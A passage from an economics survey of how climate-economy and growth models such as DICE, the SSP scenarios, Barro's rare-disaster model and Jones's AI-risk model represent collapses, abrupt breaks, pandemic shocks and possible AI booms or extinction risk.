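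As an alternative, he borrowed the Lotka-Volterra equations, which biologists use to model predators and prey. In his model, greenhouse gases are the predator and output is the prey. Output grows by 3 percent a year, minus half a percentage point for every degree of warming, so it shrinks above 6 °C of warming. World output rises from $68 trillion to $303 trillion, then falls to about $40 trillion after 500 years. This collapse depends on emissions per dollar of output staying constant. If emissions per dollar fall fast enough, growth continues.

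### Damages of up to 98 percent

In *Economists' erroneous estimates of damages from climate change* (2021), Keen, Lenton and colleagues kept the quadratic damage curve but raised its coefficient from 0.00236 to 0.16236 and then to 0.18236. The highest value implies an 18 percent loss of output at only 1 °C of warming, so this was a stress test, not a forecast.

The planner in the model responded by cutting industrial emissions to zero at once. Warming still reached 2.32 °C in the harsher run, where damages peaked at 98.46 percent of output and consumption fell below $400 per person a year. Growth later resumed, and in the milder run the economy caught up with the standard one by 2500. DICE allows the planner to remove carbon from the air from 2160. Without this option, the economy still recovered, but more slowly.

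With a coefficient of 0.19236, the solver stopped with an error instead of producing a solution that showed total collapse. In its last attempt, capital fell from 223 to 0.07 trillion dollars in five years, which the capital equation does not allow. At this coefficient, warming of 2.28 °C would eliminate all output, and warming on the attempted path came within about 0.01 °C of that level.

Keen and colleagues conclude that DICE cannot generate a collapse at any level of damages. They blame its production function, its assumption of full employment, and technology that improves regardless of what happens to the economy. The ratio of capital to output supports them, since it fell to 0.05 in the harsher run, meaning that annual output was worth twenty times the capital used to produce it. In the United States, the ratio was 3.36 in 2019 and has never been below 1.

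They are right about a permanent collapse, but most people would call a fall to $400 a year a collapse, whatever happens centuries later. Their runs also let the planner choose the best climate policy from the start, whereas Ackerman and colleagues found the bad outcomes in runs without new policy.

DICE's modellers have mostly answered such criticism by limiting what they claim. William Nordhaus wrote in 2008 that models like his "have limited utility in looking at the potential for catastrophic events". Barrage and Nordhaus acknowledge that the studies behind their damage curve generally omit extreme events and social unrest, among other things. To account for everything missing, they use their judgement and add half a percent of output to estimated damages at 3 °C. This doesn't rebut the stress test, but it suggests that the test used DICE well outside its intended purpose.

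In a related dispute about a different model, Keen, Lenton and colleagues objected to an estimate that climate tipping points would lower consumption by only 1.4 percent at 6 °C of warming (*Estimates of economic and environmental damages from tipping points cannot be reconciled*). Dietz, Rising and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to Keen et al*, answered that the estimate covered only the loss on top of other climate damages, but agreed that it was probably too low. They saw a key uncertainty in whether warming lowers the level of output or its growth rate.

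### Damage to output, capital or technology

A small example shows the difference between applying a loss of 1 percent a year to output, to the capital stock and to TFP. The workforce is constant, people save 24 percent of output, 10 percent of capital wears out each year, and output per worker would otherwise grow by 2 percent a year. The table shows how far output is below its undamaged path in each case.

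| Years | 1% of each year's output | 1% of capital each year | 1% of TFP each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −1.2% | −2.0% | −11% |
| 25 | −1.4% | −3.0% | −27% |
| 50 | −1.4% | −3.3% | −49% |
| 100 | −1.4% | −3.4% | −75% |

Damage to capital costs more than damage to output, partly because 1 percent of capital is worth about 2 percent of a year's output. Both lower the level of output but not its long-run growth rate. Damage to TFP accumulates, and it lowers growth in output per worker from 2 percent a year to about 0.6 percent. If the damage removed more than 1.4 percent of TFP a year, living standards would fall for as long as it lasted.

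Dietz and Stern (2014), in *Endogenous growth, convexity of damages and climate risk*, built both kinds of damage into DICE. In one version, part of the damage destroys capital, and since firms learn by investing, the economy loses knowledge too. In the other, part of the damage falls on TFP:

next year's A = (1 − damage to A) × (1 − 0.01) × A + 0.0003 × investment^0.373

Here A is TFP, 1 percent of it wears out each year and investment adds to it.

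Without climate policy, consumption per person in standard DICE grows to more than 15 times its 2005 level by 2205. The multiple is 13.3 if damages hit capital and 11.4 if they hit total factor productivity (TFP). Total damages at a given temperature are the same in all three cases. With Weitzman's steeper damage curve, the multiples for the capital and TFP cases fall to 8.3 and 5.8. If damages take half of output at 4 °C, it matters little whether they hit capital or TFP, since consumption peaks before 2100 and ends around or below its present level either way.

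Keen and colleagues expect consumption in these runs to recover after 2205, as it does in their own runs. This is less certain when damages reach TFP, because technology then no longer improves independently of the economy. If lasting damage took 1 percent of TFP a year and the workforce were constant, then by the equation above TFP would eventually settle at about 23 percent of the level it would otherwise approach, and output at about 12 percent. A recovery would require the damage to subside.

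The evidence for growth damages is disputed. Cooke took his figure of half a percentage point per degree from a study of past temperatures and incomes, and Dietz and Stern pointed to a growing number of such studies. Eight years later, Dietz and colleagues wrote that the latest evidence does not support damages that fall purely on growth. In their model, such damages would raise the estimated cost of a tonne of carbon dioxide almost a hundredfold.

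### Adding deaths

None of these versions lets warming kill anyone. Bressler (2021), in *The mortality cost of carbon*, changed this by replacing the fixed population path in the 2016 version of DICE with

next year's population = this year's population × (1 + b − m × (1 + extra mortality))

where b is the birth rate and m is the ordinary death rate. Extra mortality rises with the temperature, and rises faster as the world gets hotter. Bressler estimated it from three large studies of climate and health.

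With 4.1 °C of warming by 2100, the model projects 83 million additional deaths this century, less than 1 percent of a population of more than 10 billion. In the production function, losing that many workers lowers output by about half a percent and slightly raises output per person. Yet counting these deaths raises the social cost of carbon, the damage in today's money from one more tonne of carbon dioxide, from $37 to $258. It also changes the best policy in the model, which limits warming in 2100 to 2.4 °C instead of 3.5 °C.

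Nearly all of this increase comes from the value placed on the lost lives. The main estimate values a year of life at four times average world consumption, or nearly $48,000. If a year were valued at average consumption, the cost of carbon would be $135, and at sixteen times that value it would be $789. Uncertainty about the deaths matters as much, with a range from −$69 to $545 around the main estimate. Bressler also leaves out deaths from infectious disease, war, hunger and floods, so the total may well be too low.

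When a model like DICE includes deaths, its welfare formula can count them as gains. In the version that Dietz and Stern describe, one person's well-being is −2/√c, where c is consumption. This is negative however rich the person is, so removing people raises the total. The problem doesn't matter while population is fixed, because adding a constant to everyone's well-being then changes no decision. Once people can die, that constant determines whether a death counts as a loss. Bressler therefore had to set the level of well-being to match a chosen value of life.

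### Using these repairs for other disasters

Bressler's population equation would work for a pandemic or a war. A modeller can replace the effect of temperature with a single year in which 30 percent of people die, and let the survivors have children at the usual rate. Population then grows from its new level, without the automatic rebound toward 10.8 billion in standard DICE. The corrected welfare formula also applies, though the value placed on a life is doubtful at this scale because economists usually derive it from what people pay to avoid small risks of death.

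Dietz and Stern's capital equation can also be used for disasters unrelated to warming, since bombing or abandonment can destroy capital as readily as storms can. The form of their TFP equation can be reused too, but it would need a new estimate of how much technology a society loses when many people die, which cannot come from studies of temperature. A steeper damage curve or a more sensitive climate would not help model such disasters, because both act only through warming.

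The long time steps still average out short crises. Shortening them makes the model more realistic only if modellers also add what happens within each step, such as firms failing while they wait for supplies. As Dietz and Stern point out, DICE has no adjustment costs.

These repairs do not add thresholds to the economy either. In the harsher run by Keen and colleagues, people live on less than $400 a year, yet the population still follows its usual path. Bressler's equation would not change this, because in it deaths depend on temperature, not poverty. If death rates also rose when consumption fell below subsistence, a large shock could kill more people in the following years, and recovery would no longer be automatic.

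DICE also has a single representative household. If everyone loses a tenth of their consumption, the model gives the same result as if a tenth of people lose everything. The single household also means that Bressler has to value every death at the world average. One of the health studies he used put the mortality part of the cost of carbon at $38 a tonne when it valued lives by regional income and years of life lost, and at $149 when it valued every life equally, as Bressler's model does. Dividing the world into regions would allow for such differences, but each region would still employ all of its surviving workers.

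## How well have smooth long-run projections coped with real breaks?

The extreme damages in the last section were hypothetical, but economists can test a growth model against real events by fitting it to old data and comparing its forecasts with what happened next. Millner and McDermott ran this test on the growth model inside DICE in *Model confirmation in climate economics* (2016), using US data from 1870 to 2010.

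### Forecasting the twentieth century

DICE assumes that TFP growth starts at one rate and declines smoothly toward a lower one. Millner and McDermott estimated the starting rate and the speed of decline from data for 1870 to 1920. They then projected TFP forward and combined it with the usual capital equation to forecast GDP. They also gave the model a large advantage by using the actual size of the workforce in every forecast year.

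The fitted curve follows TFP closely up to 1920 but falls well short of it in the second half of the twentieth century. Productivity surged after the Second World War, and the earlier data show no sign of this. Lower projected investment then magnifies the error in GDP, so if projected TFP stays 30 percent too low, projected output ends up about 40 percent too low.

A single forecast can fail by bad luck, so Millner and McDermott repeated the exercise. For every year from 1900 to 1980, they fitted the model to the previous 30 years and forecast the next 30. They did the same with 50-year periods for every year from 1920 to 1960. Each forecast was a range based on 95 percent confidence intervals for the TFP parameters. In most years, actual growth over the next 30 years fell outside the range. The 50-year forecasts did poorly when they started before the war and well when they started after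 it.

The 81 forecasts cover overlapping 30-year periods, so they are weaker evidence than 81 separate forecasts would be. The years from 1900 to 2010 contain fewer than four separate 30-year periods. The ranges also cover only uncertainty about the parameters, not wars and depressions, and wider ranges would have missed less often. And DICE models the whole world, where booms and slumps in different countries partly cancel out.

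I still take the main result seriously, because the model missed the largest change in productivity growth in the data. Making technology endogenous didn't help. When Millner and McDermott tried the same test on Dietz and Stern's two growth models, the models either had no form suitable for estimation or gave wildly unstable forecasts. The test doesn't show how well the original model would handle a sudden loss of workers, because it was given the actual workforce figures.

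### Five storylines for the century

Many other IAMs take GDP from outside scenarios, and Millner and McDermott point out that nobody can test these in advance. Climate researchers now mostly use the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs), five storylines about how the world might develop by 2100. Their designers started by asking how hard it will be to cut emissions and to adapt to a warmer climate. Modelling teams then turned each storyline into numbers for population, education, urbanisation and GDP. Three teams each projected GDP for all five pathways, so there were originally fifteen GDP projections.

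The table uses figures from Welch (2024), *The IPCC Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs)*. The growth rates are calculated from his figure of $9,700 for world income per person in 2010. The last column gives his estimate of the chance that income in 2100 will be lower than in the pathway.

| Pathway | People in 2100 | Income per person in 2100 | Average growth a year | Chance of lower income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
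| SSP1, sustainability | 7.0 billion | $81,000 | 2.4% | 70% |
| SSP2, middle of the road | 9.0 billion | $59,000 | 2.0% | 6% |
| SSP3, regional rivalry | 12.6 billion | $21,000 | 0.9% | below 0.0000001% |
| SSP4, inequality | 9.3 billion | $38,000 | 1.5% | 0.00055% |
| SSP5, fossil-fuelled development | 7.4 billion | $140,000 | 3.0% | 99.998% |

Buhaug and Vestby (2019), in *On Growth Projections in the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways*, found that the GDP models behind the SSPs leave out negative shocks such as wars, coups and collapses in commodity prices. The three teams that built these models all used a version of the Solow model in which poor countries catch up with rich ones as their people become better educated. The projections also leave out explosive growth, since even the fastest pathway averages only a tenth of the growth rate that economists call explosive.

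The effect is largest in the poorest countries. Buhaug and Vestby looked at twelve countries where income per person was below $1,000 in 2013 and economies had grown by an average of 0.1 percent a year since 1970. In the OECD's version of SSP3, one of the two most pessimistic pathways, these countries grow by 3.2 percent a year until 2100. Over 87 years, the old rate would make them 9 percent richer and the projected rate more than 15 times as rich. Fourteen of the fifteen projections have this kind of catch-up, and they give especially fast growth to countries whose output has fallen most often. The exception is one team's version of SSP3, which freezes school enrolment at 2010 rates.

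Petrova and Hegre (2024) added the cost of armed conflict to the projections. They found that national income in countries such as Afghanistan, Niger and Yemen could be 50 to 70 percent lower at the end of the century than in existing projections.

Buhaug and Vestby accept that the Solow model works well for the countries that produce most of the world's GDP. This is somewhat reassuring for climate research, because those countries also produce most of the world's emissions. It is less reassuring for projections of AI's effects, because AI could cause a sudden break in those same economies.

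Welch objects instead that the pathways are too extreme. In his alternative model, world income per person grows by an average of 1.9 percent a year, and growth in a single year typically differs from this by 1.7 percentage points. His central forecast for 2100 is $75,000 per person, with a 99 percent range of $52,000 to $107,000. SSP3 and SSP4 fall far below this range, and SSP5 is far above it. He suggests some of the pathways may be about as likely as an asteroid impact or a nuclear war.

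These tiny probabilities depend on the assumption that the trend never changes. Good and bad years mostly cancel out over eight decades, so the model's range for average growth is narrow. If the trend itself is uncertain, with a standard deviation of half a percentage point, the 95 percent range for 2100 widens from $55,000–$101,000 to about $33,000–$172,000, which includes SSP4 and SSP5.

Welch warns that his model probably assumes too much stability. He cites another statistical model whose 99 percent range for growth in the OECD countries is −0.6 to 4.4 percent a year, compared with 1.5 to 2.4 percent for the world in his own model. His probabilities are therefore a poor guide to how likely a break is, but they show how far the pathways depart from recent trends.

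The two criticisms of SSP3 are compatible. World income can grow implausibly slowly in a scenario while the poorest countries grow implausibly fast.

### AI in long-run scenarios

Carlsen, Nykvist and colleagues (2024) argue in *Chasing artificial intelligence in shared socioeconomic pathways* that AI could affect every driver in the SSPs and quickly make today's scenarios obsolete. Their commentary has no model, so it doesn't estimate the size of the effect. The argument is most convincing for GDP. Education is the main source of catch-up growth in the SSPs, and that link could weaken if machines take over the work of educated people. Population would probably respond more slowly, unless AI caused a catastrophe.

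The revisions published since then appear to leave AI out. IIASA (2023), the research institute in Austria that hosts the SSP data, planned to update the numbers first and the storylines later. Dellink, Chateau and colleagues (2024), in *Updating the economic projections of the SSPs*, followed this plan. They cited demographic change, volatile resource prices, the pandemic and the war in Ukraine as reasons for the update. Slides from IAMC (2024), the consortium of IAM developers, present a second team's results, which have lower average incomes in every pathway, partly because productivity gains are slower and smaller than before. In May 2025, IIASA's *Basic Drivers* (2025) replaced the 2017 population and GDP projections with the updated ones.

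New scenarios also take a long time to reach the models that use them. GCAM, a large model of energy, land and the economy, still used SSP projections from 2013 when its developers proposed an update in October 2025, according to PNNL's *Core Model Proposal #399* (2025). At that pace, an AI storyline written today could take a decade to affect some climate results.

Some researchers have added AI to an IAM themselves. Ye, Tol and Wang (2026), in *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*, gave DICE a separate AI sector with its own capital and workers. Its output affects the rest of the economy in two ways. It raises the share of income that goes to capital, which represents automation, and it speeds up technology:

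TFP growth = DICE's own TFP growth + θ × extra AI output / A^β

Here A is TFP, extra AI output is the amount beyond what standard DICE implies, θ sets the strength of the effect, and β works as in the idea equation.

Ye and colleagues projected growth in two cases. If AI resembles earlier information technology, income per person grows by about 2.1 percent a year in the second half of the century, compared with 1.8 percent in 2100 without AI. If it resembles an industrial revolution, growth rises to 4.1 percent by 2100. Without stronger climate policy, AI adds 0.1 °C of warming by 2100 in the first case and 0.8 °C in the second.

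They call the second case explosive, but its growth is far below 30 percent a year. It also arrives gradually, because AI capital has to build up through investment and both effects change smoothly with AI output. A modeller could force a leap by making the AI sector's own technology jump. Sudden job losses would need a new equation, because a fixed share of workers is in the AI sector and everyone else works elsewhere in the economy.

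An older study, *Modeling Artificial Intelligence and Exploring its Impact* (Scott, Solórzano and colleagues, 2017), tried to forecast AI itself. It added scores from 0 to 10 for six areas of AI to International Futures, a model of 186 countries that the Pardee Center at the University of Denver maintains. The areas were machine learning, computer vision, language, robotics, connected devices and reasoning. In 2015 the scores ranged from 1 for reasoning to 3 for computer vision and machine learning. Each score then grows at its own rate, which the researchers set by judgement from test results, investment and research activity.

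General AI appears in the model when reasoning reaches 5 and the other five areas reach 10. A second index, which works roughly like human IQ, then starts at about 60 and rises as reasoning improves.

| Scenario | General AI appears | Superintelligence appears |
|---|---|---|
| Main forecast | 2040–2050 | Around 2090 |
| Twice the pace | Around 2030 | Around 2050 |
| Half the pace | Around 2051 | Not before 2100 |

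In the main forecast, language reached a score of 9 or 10 only around 2050. Scott and colleagues defined a 10 as near-human transcription and translation, plus complex conversation on subjects the machine had not been specifically trained on. Language models could do most of this by the mid-2020s. The smooth index was about 25 years too slow, even though Scott and colleagues had good data on recent progress in language.

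The AI scores also had no effect on the rest of International Futures. Scott and colleagues left the links to productivity, jobs and trade for later work, so even the scenario with superintelligence in 2050 had the same GDP as the others.

### What a few extreme months did to forecasting models

The 2020 pandemic is the best recent example of an abrupt fall in employment. US employers cut about 22 million jobs, or 14 percent of the total, between February and April. Nearly all of these workers survived and many soon returned to work, so the episode resembles displacement more than population loss, although it was caused by lockdowns rather than machines.

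Even simple averages became misleading during the pandemic. Average hourly pay in the United States rose by 4.7 percent in April 2020, mostly because low-paid workers had lost their jobs and were no longer counted. AI could raise average pay in the same way if it replaced low-paid workers first, or lower it if it replaced well-paid workers first.

Estimates of the trend went wrong too. The Hodrick-Prescott filter, a standard tool for separating trend from temporary ups and downs, gives the latest quarter a weight of about 20 percent in its latest trend estimate. US output fell by roughly 8 percent in the second quarter of 2020, so the filter would count about 1.6 percentage points of that temporary fall as a loss of trend output. If AI permanently raised output by 20 percent in one quarter, the filter would make the reverse error, at first counting 4 points as trend and 16 as a temporary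 boom. A central bank might then raise interest rates to cool an economy that was not overheating.

Forecasting models did worse, because the usual way of fitting them squares each error. Suppose a forecaster has 20 years of monthly data in which employment growth typically deviates from its average by 0.2 percentage points, and 70 percent of one month's deviation carries over to the next. Then employment falls by 14 percent in one month, rises by 3 percent in the next and returns to normal growth. The month of the 14 percent fall now has about 20 times the weight of the previous 20 years combined. When the forecaster refits the model, the carry-over changes from 70 to −16 percent, and the typical forecast error grows from 0.14 to 0.9 percentage points.

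If a forecaster made no adjustment for 2020, their model would predict that large job losses partly reverse a month later. It would therefore predict rehiring even if AI caused lasting job losses.

Economists adopted three main fixes. Frank Schorfheide and Dongho Song (2021) left the crisis months out when they estimated their model. In the example, this restores the carry-over of 70 percent. Michele Lenza and Giorgio Primiceri (2022) let the size of shocks jump in March 2020 and then fade, so the extreme months barely affect the estimated relationships but widen the forecast range. They found that dropping those months is acceptable for estimating the relationships but greatly understates forecast uncertainty. Serena Ng (2021) treated the pandemic as a new kind of shock and used Covid indicators to remove its effects from the data before estimating the model.

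The same fixes would produce very different forecasts during an AI boom. Suppose TFP growth averaged 1 percent a year for 50 years, with a typical deviation of 1 percentage point, and then AI raises it to 6 percent. The table shows the forecasts for the fourth year, made after three years of growth at 6 percent.

| Treatment of the three new years | Central forecast | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 1.3% | −2 to 4% |
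| Drop them | 1.0% | −1 to 3% |
| Let volatility rise and stay high | 1.0% | −9 to 11% |
| Add an AI variable, and assume the boost continues | 6.0% | 4 to 8% |
| Add an AI variable, and assume the boost ends | 1.0% | −1 to 3% |

If growth stays at 6 percent, dropping the new years is the worst choice, because TFP would be 62 percent above the forecast after another ten years. Letting volatility change keeps the true growth rate inside the forecast range, but treats the boom as a run of positive random shocks. Only the AI variable gives the right central forecast, and only if the forecaster already believes that the boost will last. If AI instead caused a one-off leap over three years, dropping the new years would give the right growth forecast, as long as the forecaster started from the new, higher level of TFP.

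In 2020, forecasters had good reason to treat the pandemic shock as temporary. They knew when it began, could follow it in daily counts of cases and deaths, and expected it to end. An AI boom would have no clear start, and forecasters would have no agreed measure of AI to put in their models. Spending on AI might rise steadily for years before productivity jumped.

Long-run scenario builders also treated the pandemic as temporary. *SSP economic growth projections* (2023) added the pandemic and recent World Bank and International Monetary Fund forecasts to the GDP paths. It then returned GDP per person to the original projections by the end of the century, to preserve the storylines. If modellers treated the first years of an AI boom the same way, the boom would raise projected GDP for a while but leave the figure for 2100 almost unchanged.

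## How do models represent a disaster that may come at an unknown date?

Forecasters in 2020 had to deal with a shock that had already happened, and most of the experiments so far have treated disasters the same way. The modeller cuts the population or damages the economy, and the people in the model respond afterwards. Economists call this an unforeseen shock, or "MIT shock". Nobody in the model expects it, but once it hits, everyone foresees the rest of the path. This is a reasonable way to study the aftermath of a catastrophe, but it leaves out what people do beforehand if they know one may come, and how much they would give up to prevent it.

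Modellers represent the risk with a hazard rate, the yearly chance of an event given that it has not happened yet. With a constant hazard rate h, the chance that the event does not happen within T years is exp(−hT). A hazard of 1 percent a year gives a 74 percent chance of avoiding the event for 30 years and a 37 percent chance for 100. If the hazard changes over time, the chance depends only on its total over the period, so a hazard that rises steadily from zero to 2 percent over 30 years also gives 74 percent.

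Nobody knows the hazard rate for a new technology. Suppose people think it is equally likely to be zero or 2 percent a year. After 30 years without a disaster, they should put the chance of the higher figure at 35 percent, and their average estimate of the hazard rate falls from 1 to 0.7 percent. In all the models below, people know the odds from the start, so they do not learn in this way.

### How a possible disaster changes saving

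People in the Ramsey model discount future well-being at rate ρ. If extinction is possible, they also weight each future year by the chance of being alive to enjoy it:

weight on year t = e^(−ρt) × e^(−ht) = e^(−(ρ+h)t)

The hazard rate adds to the discount rate if the disaster ends everything and nobody can change its likelihood. People save less because they may never get to spend their savings.

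A disaster with survivors is different. Suppose it destroys a share b of capital and lowers technology enough for output to fall by the same share. Saving then pays less on average, because some of the capital may be lost. But survivors would be poor, and every dollar they had left would be worth more to them. The discount rate in effect changes by

−h × ((1 − b)^(1−φ) − 1)

where φ, as before, measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If φ is above one, the second force is stronger and people save more.

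The table uses both formulas to show where a Ramsey economy settles while a disaster is possible but has not yet happened. The economy has ρ at 1 percent, φ at 1.5, a capital exponent of 0.3, and the growth and depreciation rates from the earlier Solow example.

| Risk of 1% a year | Discount rate in effect | Return on capital | Saving rate | Output per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 4.0% | 26.7% | – |
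| Extinction | 2.0% | 5.0% | 24.0% | −4.4% |
| Loss of 40% of capital and output | 0.7% | 3.7% | 27.6% | +1.4% |

The threat of a disaster changes the economy before anything happens, and how it changes depends on the kind of disaster. If a disaster might kill people but leave machines intact, people have little reason to build up capital, because the survivors would have more of it than they could use.

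Whether investment rises or falls also depends on preferences. In the Ramsey model, φ sets both how much people dislike risk and how reluctant they are to shift consumption between years. Many disaster models separate the two with a formula named after Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin. Fernández-Villaverde and Levintal use it to model people who are fairly willing to shift consumption between years. In their model, investment falls when people learn that the next disaster would reduce output by 45 percent instead of 40.

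### Barro's rare disasters

Economists first took rare disasters seriously when trying to explain why stocks have earned far more than safe government bills. Ordinary ups and downs in the economy are too mild to explain the gap. Thomas Rietz suggested in 1988 that investors fear something like another Great Depression. Most economists thought this explanation required implausibly frequent and severe disasters, so Barro (2006), in *Rare Disasters and Asset Markets in the Twentieth Century*, counted the disasters that had occurred in that century.

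Barro found 60 episodes in 35 countries over 100 years in which GDP per person fell by at least 15 percent, not counting five that came from demobilisation after wars. That is a 1.7 percent chance per country each year. The falls ranged from 15 to 64 percent and averaged 29 percent. Most came with the two world wars and the Great Depression.

The model is as simple as possible. Output falls like fruit from a fixed number of trees, with no investment, and people eat all of it:

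log of next year's output = log of this year's output + g + ordinary shock + disaster shock

Each year, the disaster shock has a 1.7 percent chance of being log(1 − b), where b comes from the list of 60 episodes, and is otherwise zero. Barro sets g at 2.5 percent, the standard deviation of ordinary shocks at 2 percent, ρ at 3 percent and φ at 3 or 4. In 40 percent of disasters, the government also partly defaults on its bills, usually through inflation.

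The rows for the model in this table follow from Barro's formulas and list of disasters.

| | Real return on bills | Extra return on stocks |
|---|---|---|
| G7 countries, long-run average | −0.1% | 7.2% |
| Model without disasters, φ = 4 | 12.7% | 0.2% |
| Model with disasters, φ = 4 | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| Model with disasters, φ = 3 | 6.1% | 1.6% |

Adding disasters brings the model much closer to the data, although a large gap remains. The ten worst episodes, with losses of 45 percent or more, account for 85 percent of the extra return that disasters add when φ is 4. Two of them, Germany and Greece in the Second World War, account for 37 percent.

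This is weak evidence for a precise hazard rate. Many of the 60 episodes were parts of the same three global events, and Barro notes that counting only those events gives a frequency of 3 percent a year. The list also includes only countries that survived with usable statistics. It provides little evidence about the hazard from a technology that did not exist in the twentieth century.

Pindyck, in *Catastrophic Risk and Its Economic Implications*, calls disasters like those Barro models "generic", because only the fall in GDP and consumption matters, not its cause. The approach suits wars and depressions, but it is less suited to a sudden population loss because output per survivor may rise once the disruption is over.

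In this model, possible leaps in productivity matter much less to investors than possible disasters. If φ is 4, a chance of a 40 percent gain in output adds only about a ninth as much to the extra return on stocks as an equal chance of a 40 percent loss without default. People would already be rich when the gain arrived, so they would value it less. It may therefore be hard to infer from stock prices how likely investors think an AI boom is.

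### Tipping points in climate models

In Barro's model nobody can affect the chance of disaster. In DSICE, the version of DICE with risk, people can, because the hazard depends on warming. According to Cai, the chance of passing a tipping point in a given period is

1 − exp(−λ × degrees of warming above a threshold)

If λ is 0.003, for example, the risk per period is 0.3 percent at 1 °C above the threshold and 0.6 percent at 2 °C above it. Once the event happens, damage builds up through four stages of uncertain length to an uncertain final level.

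Before the tipping point, each tonne of carbon dioxide costs much more than in DICE, because emitting less may prevent or delay the event. An unforeseen shock could not raise the cost in advance. Once the event happens, the cost drops immediately because there is nothing left to prevent, even though most of the damage is still to come. But if one tipping point makes others more likely, crossing it can push the cost up.

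In one study, five interacting tipping points raise the initial cost of carbon nearly eightfold. William Nordhaus found that the melting of the Greenland ice sheet adds little to this cost, but he modelled the melting as gradual and certain. Cai considers the two findings consistent, because the first study also finds a small effect for Greenland when the tipping points do not interact.

The effects of separate risks do not simply add up. In DSICE, uncertain economic growth and a tipping point each raise the cost of carbon above its level in DICE, but together they raise it no further than one alone.

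### Why the usual approximations fail

A model with risk is harder to solve than one without. DICE needs one path for saving and emissions, while DSICE needs a plan for every situation the world might end up in.

Perturbation, the standard way to approximate such plans, starts from an economy without risk and adds corrections for small shocks. It is therefore inaccurate when the threat of disaster keeps the economy away from its riskless steady state. Fernández-Villaverde and Levintal measured the errors in a model where a disaster has a 0.43 percent chance of occurring each quarter and reduces output by 40 percent on average. The table shows the errors for their largest version, which tracks twelve variables. These errors are the average amounts by which the model's equations fail to balance, converted to percentages.

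| Method | Error without disasters | Error with disasters | Safe interest rate with disasters | Run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation, 1st order | 0.2% | 1.6% | 4.6% | under 0.1 s |
| Perturbation, 3rd order | 0.003% | 0.8% | 2.7% | 0.1 s |
| Perturbation, 5th order | 0.00003% | 0.6% | 2.1% | 30 s |
| Taylor projection, 2nd order | 0.003% | 0.03% | 1.5% | 3 s |
| Taylor projection, 3rd order | 0.00005% | 0.004% | 1.6% | 148 s |
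| Smolyak collocation, level 2 | 0.0008% | 0.3% | 1.5% | 56 s |
| Smolyak collocation, level 3 | 0.00004% | 0.03% | 1.5% | over 2 hours |

Third-order perturbation, a popular solution method, becomes about 300 times less accurate once disasters are possible. It gives a safe interest rate of 2.7 percent, while the four most accurate solutions all give about 1.5 percent. First-order perturbation overstates the average capital stock by more than 4 percent because it misses most of the response to risk.

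Two alternatives, Smolyak collocation and Taylor projection, keep the risk at its true size. Smolyak collocation solves the model's equations at a grid of points that includes disasters, and extrapolates outside the grid, for example when one disaster follows another. Taylor projection makes the equations hold around a single normal point, and calculates exactly what people there should expect from a disaster.

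Fernández-Villaverde and Levintal prefer Taylor projection, partly because they think the interesting economics of disasters lies in how people behave in normal times. That is right for stock prices, but the case for Taylor projection is weaker for studying the aftermath of a catastrophe, because the method makes its largest errors around unusually severe disasters. The worst error of third-order Taylor projection is about 1 percent, compared with 0.4 percent for level-3 Smolyak collocation. Researchers who mainly care about the aftermath might accept the two-hour wait for Smolyak collocation. They could also solve the model again at a disaster point, though this works poorly if the economy soon leaves that point.

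### When expected losses have no limit

Better computation does not help if the quantity a model should compute is infinite. Martin Weitzman argued in 2009 that this can happen with climate change. Limited data cannot rule out extreme warming, so the probability of an outcome may shrink only slowly as outcomes get worse, a pattern statisticians call a fat tail. An extra dollar also becomes more valuable as people get poorer. With φ at 2, it is worth 100 times as much to someone ten times poorer.

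| Consumption falls below | Chance | Value of an extra dollar | Chance × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 of today's | 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 0.1 |
| 1/100 | 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 1 |
| 1/1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 10 |

Each row adds ten times as much to the sum as the one before, so the sum grows without limit. People in such a model would give up almost everything today to guarantee themselves a little more in the future. If the chance fell a thousandfold with each row instead of tenfold, the sum would be finite and small.

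Nordhaus replied that the argument holds only in the special case where the tail is fat enough and the value of consumption rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. The second condition implies that society would pay any amount to avoid even the tiniest chance of zero consumption, but people do not behave that way. Robert Pindyck pointed out that capping the value of an extra dollar makes the sum finite, and that the case for strict climate policy can be just as strong with thin tails.

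These replies make the answer finite, but it then depends on the cap. In the example, the whole tail counts for 0.09 if consumption can fall by at most 90 percent, about 1 if it can fall by 99 percent, and about 10 if it can fall by 99.9 percent. The right cap can't be determined from data. Weitzman himself proposed a cap based on the value of human survival and accepted that results would be very sensitive to it. Cai mentions a similar fix in DSICE, which cuts off the extremes of its random growth shocks so that expected well-being stays finite.

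Extinction is in one respect easier to model than near-extinction, because a modeller can assign it a finite value directly, usually zero. The modeller then has to decide how much better than zero ordinary life is.

### Jones on growth and extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how much extinction risk is worth taking for faster growth. In the first of two models, society can run a powerful AI for T years. Consumption grows by 10 percent for each of those years, and humanity survives with probability exp(−δT), where δ is a hazard of 1 or 2 percent a year. For simplicity, Jones assumes that all the growth and risk arrive at once.

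Society should keep the AI running until

value of a year of life, in years of consumption = growth rate / δ

Jones puts the left side at 6 today, since Americans value a year of life at around $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year. If δ is 2 percent, the right side is 5, so society should never turn the AI on. If δ is 1 percent, the right side is 10, and society should run the AI until people are rich enough to value a year of life at ten years of consumption.

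When society should stop depends on φ. If φ is 1, the value of life rises slowly with income, so consumption has to grow 55-fold before that point. This takes 40 years and carries a one in three chance of extinction. If φ is 2, consumption has to grow by only 57 percent, which takes four and a half years and carries a 4 percent risk.

In the second model, society faces a one-off risk when it adopts AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. The table shows the highest acceptable risk of extinction.

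| φ | Growth of 10% a year | Infinite consumption at once | Growth of 10% and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Infinite consumption adds little to well-being when φ is 2, because well-being then has an upper limit. If a year of life is worth six years of consumption, people already enjoy six sevenths of that limit. Ordinary growth would deliver half of the remaining seventh anyway, after discounting, so infinite consumption adds at most 1/14 of the limit, or 7.1 percent.

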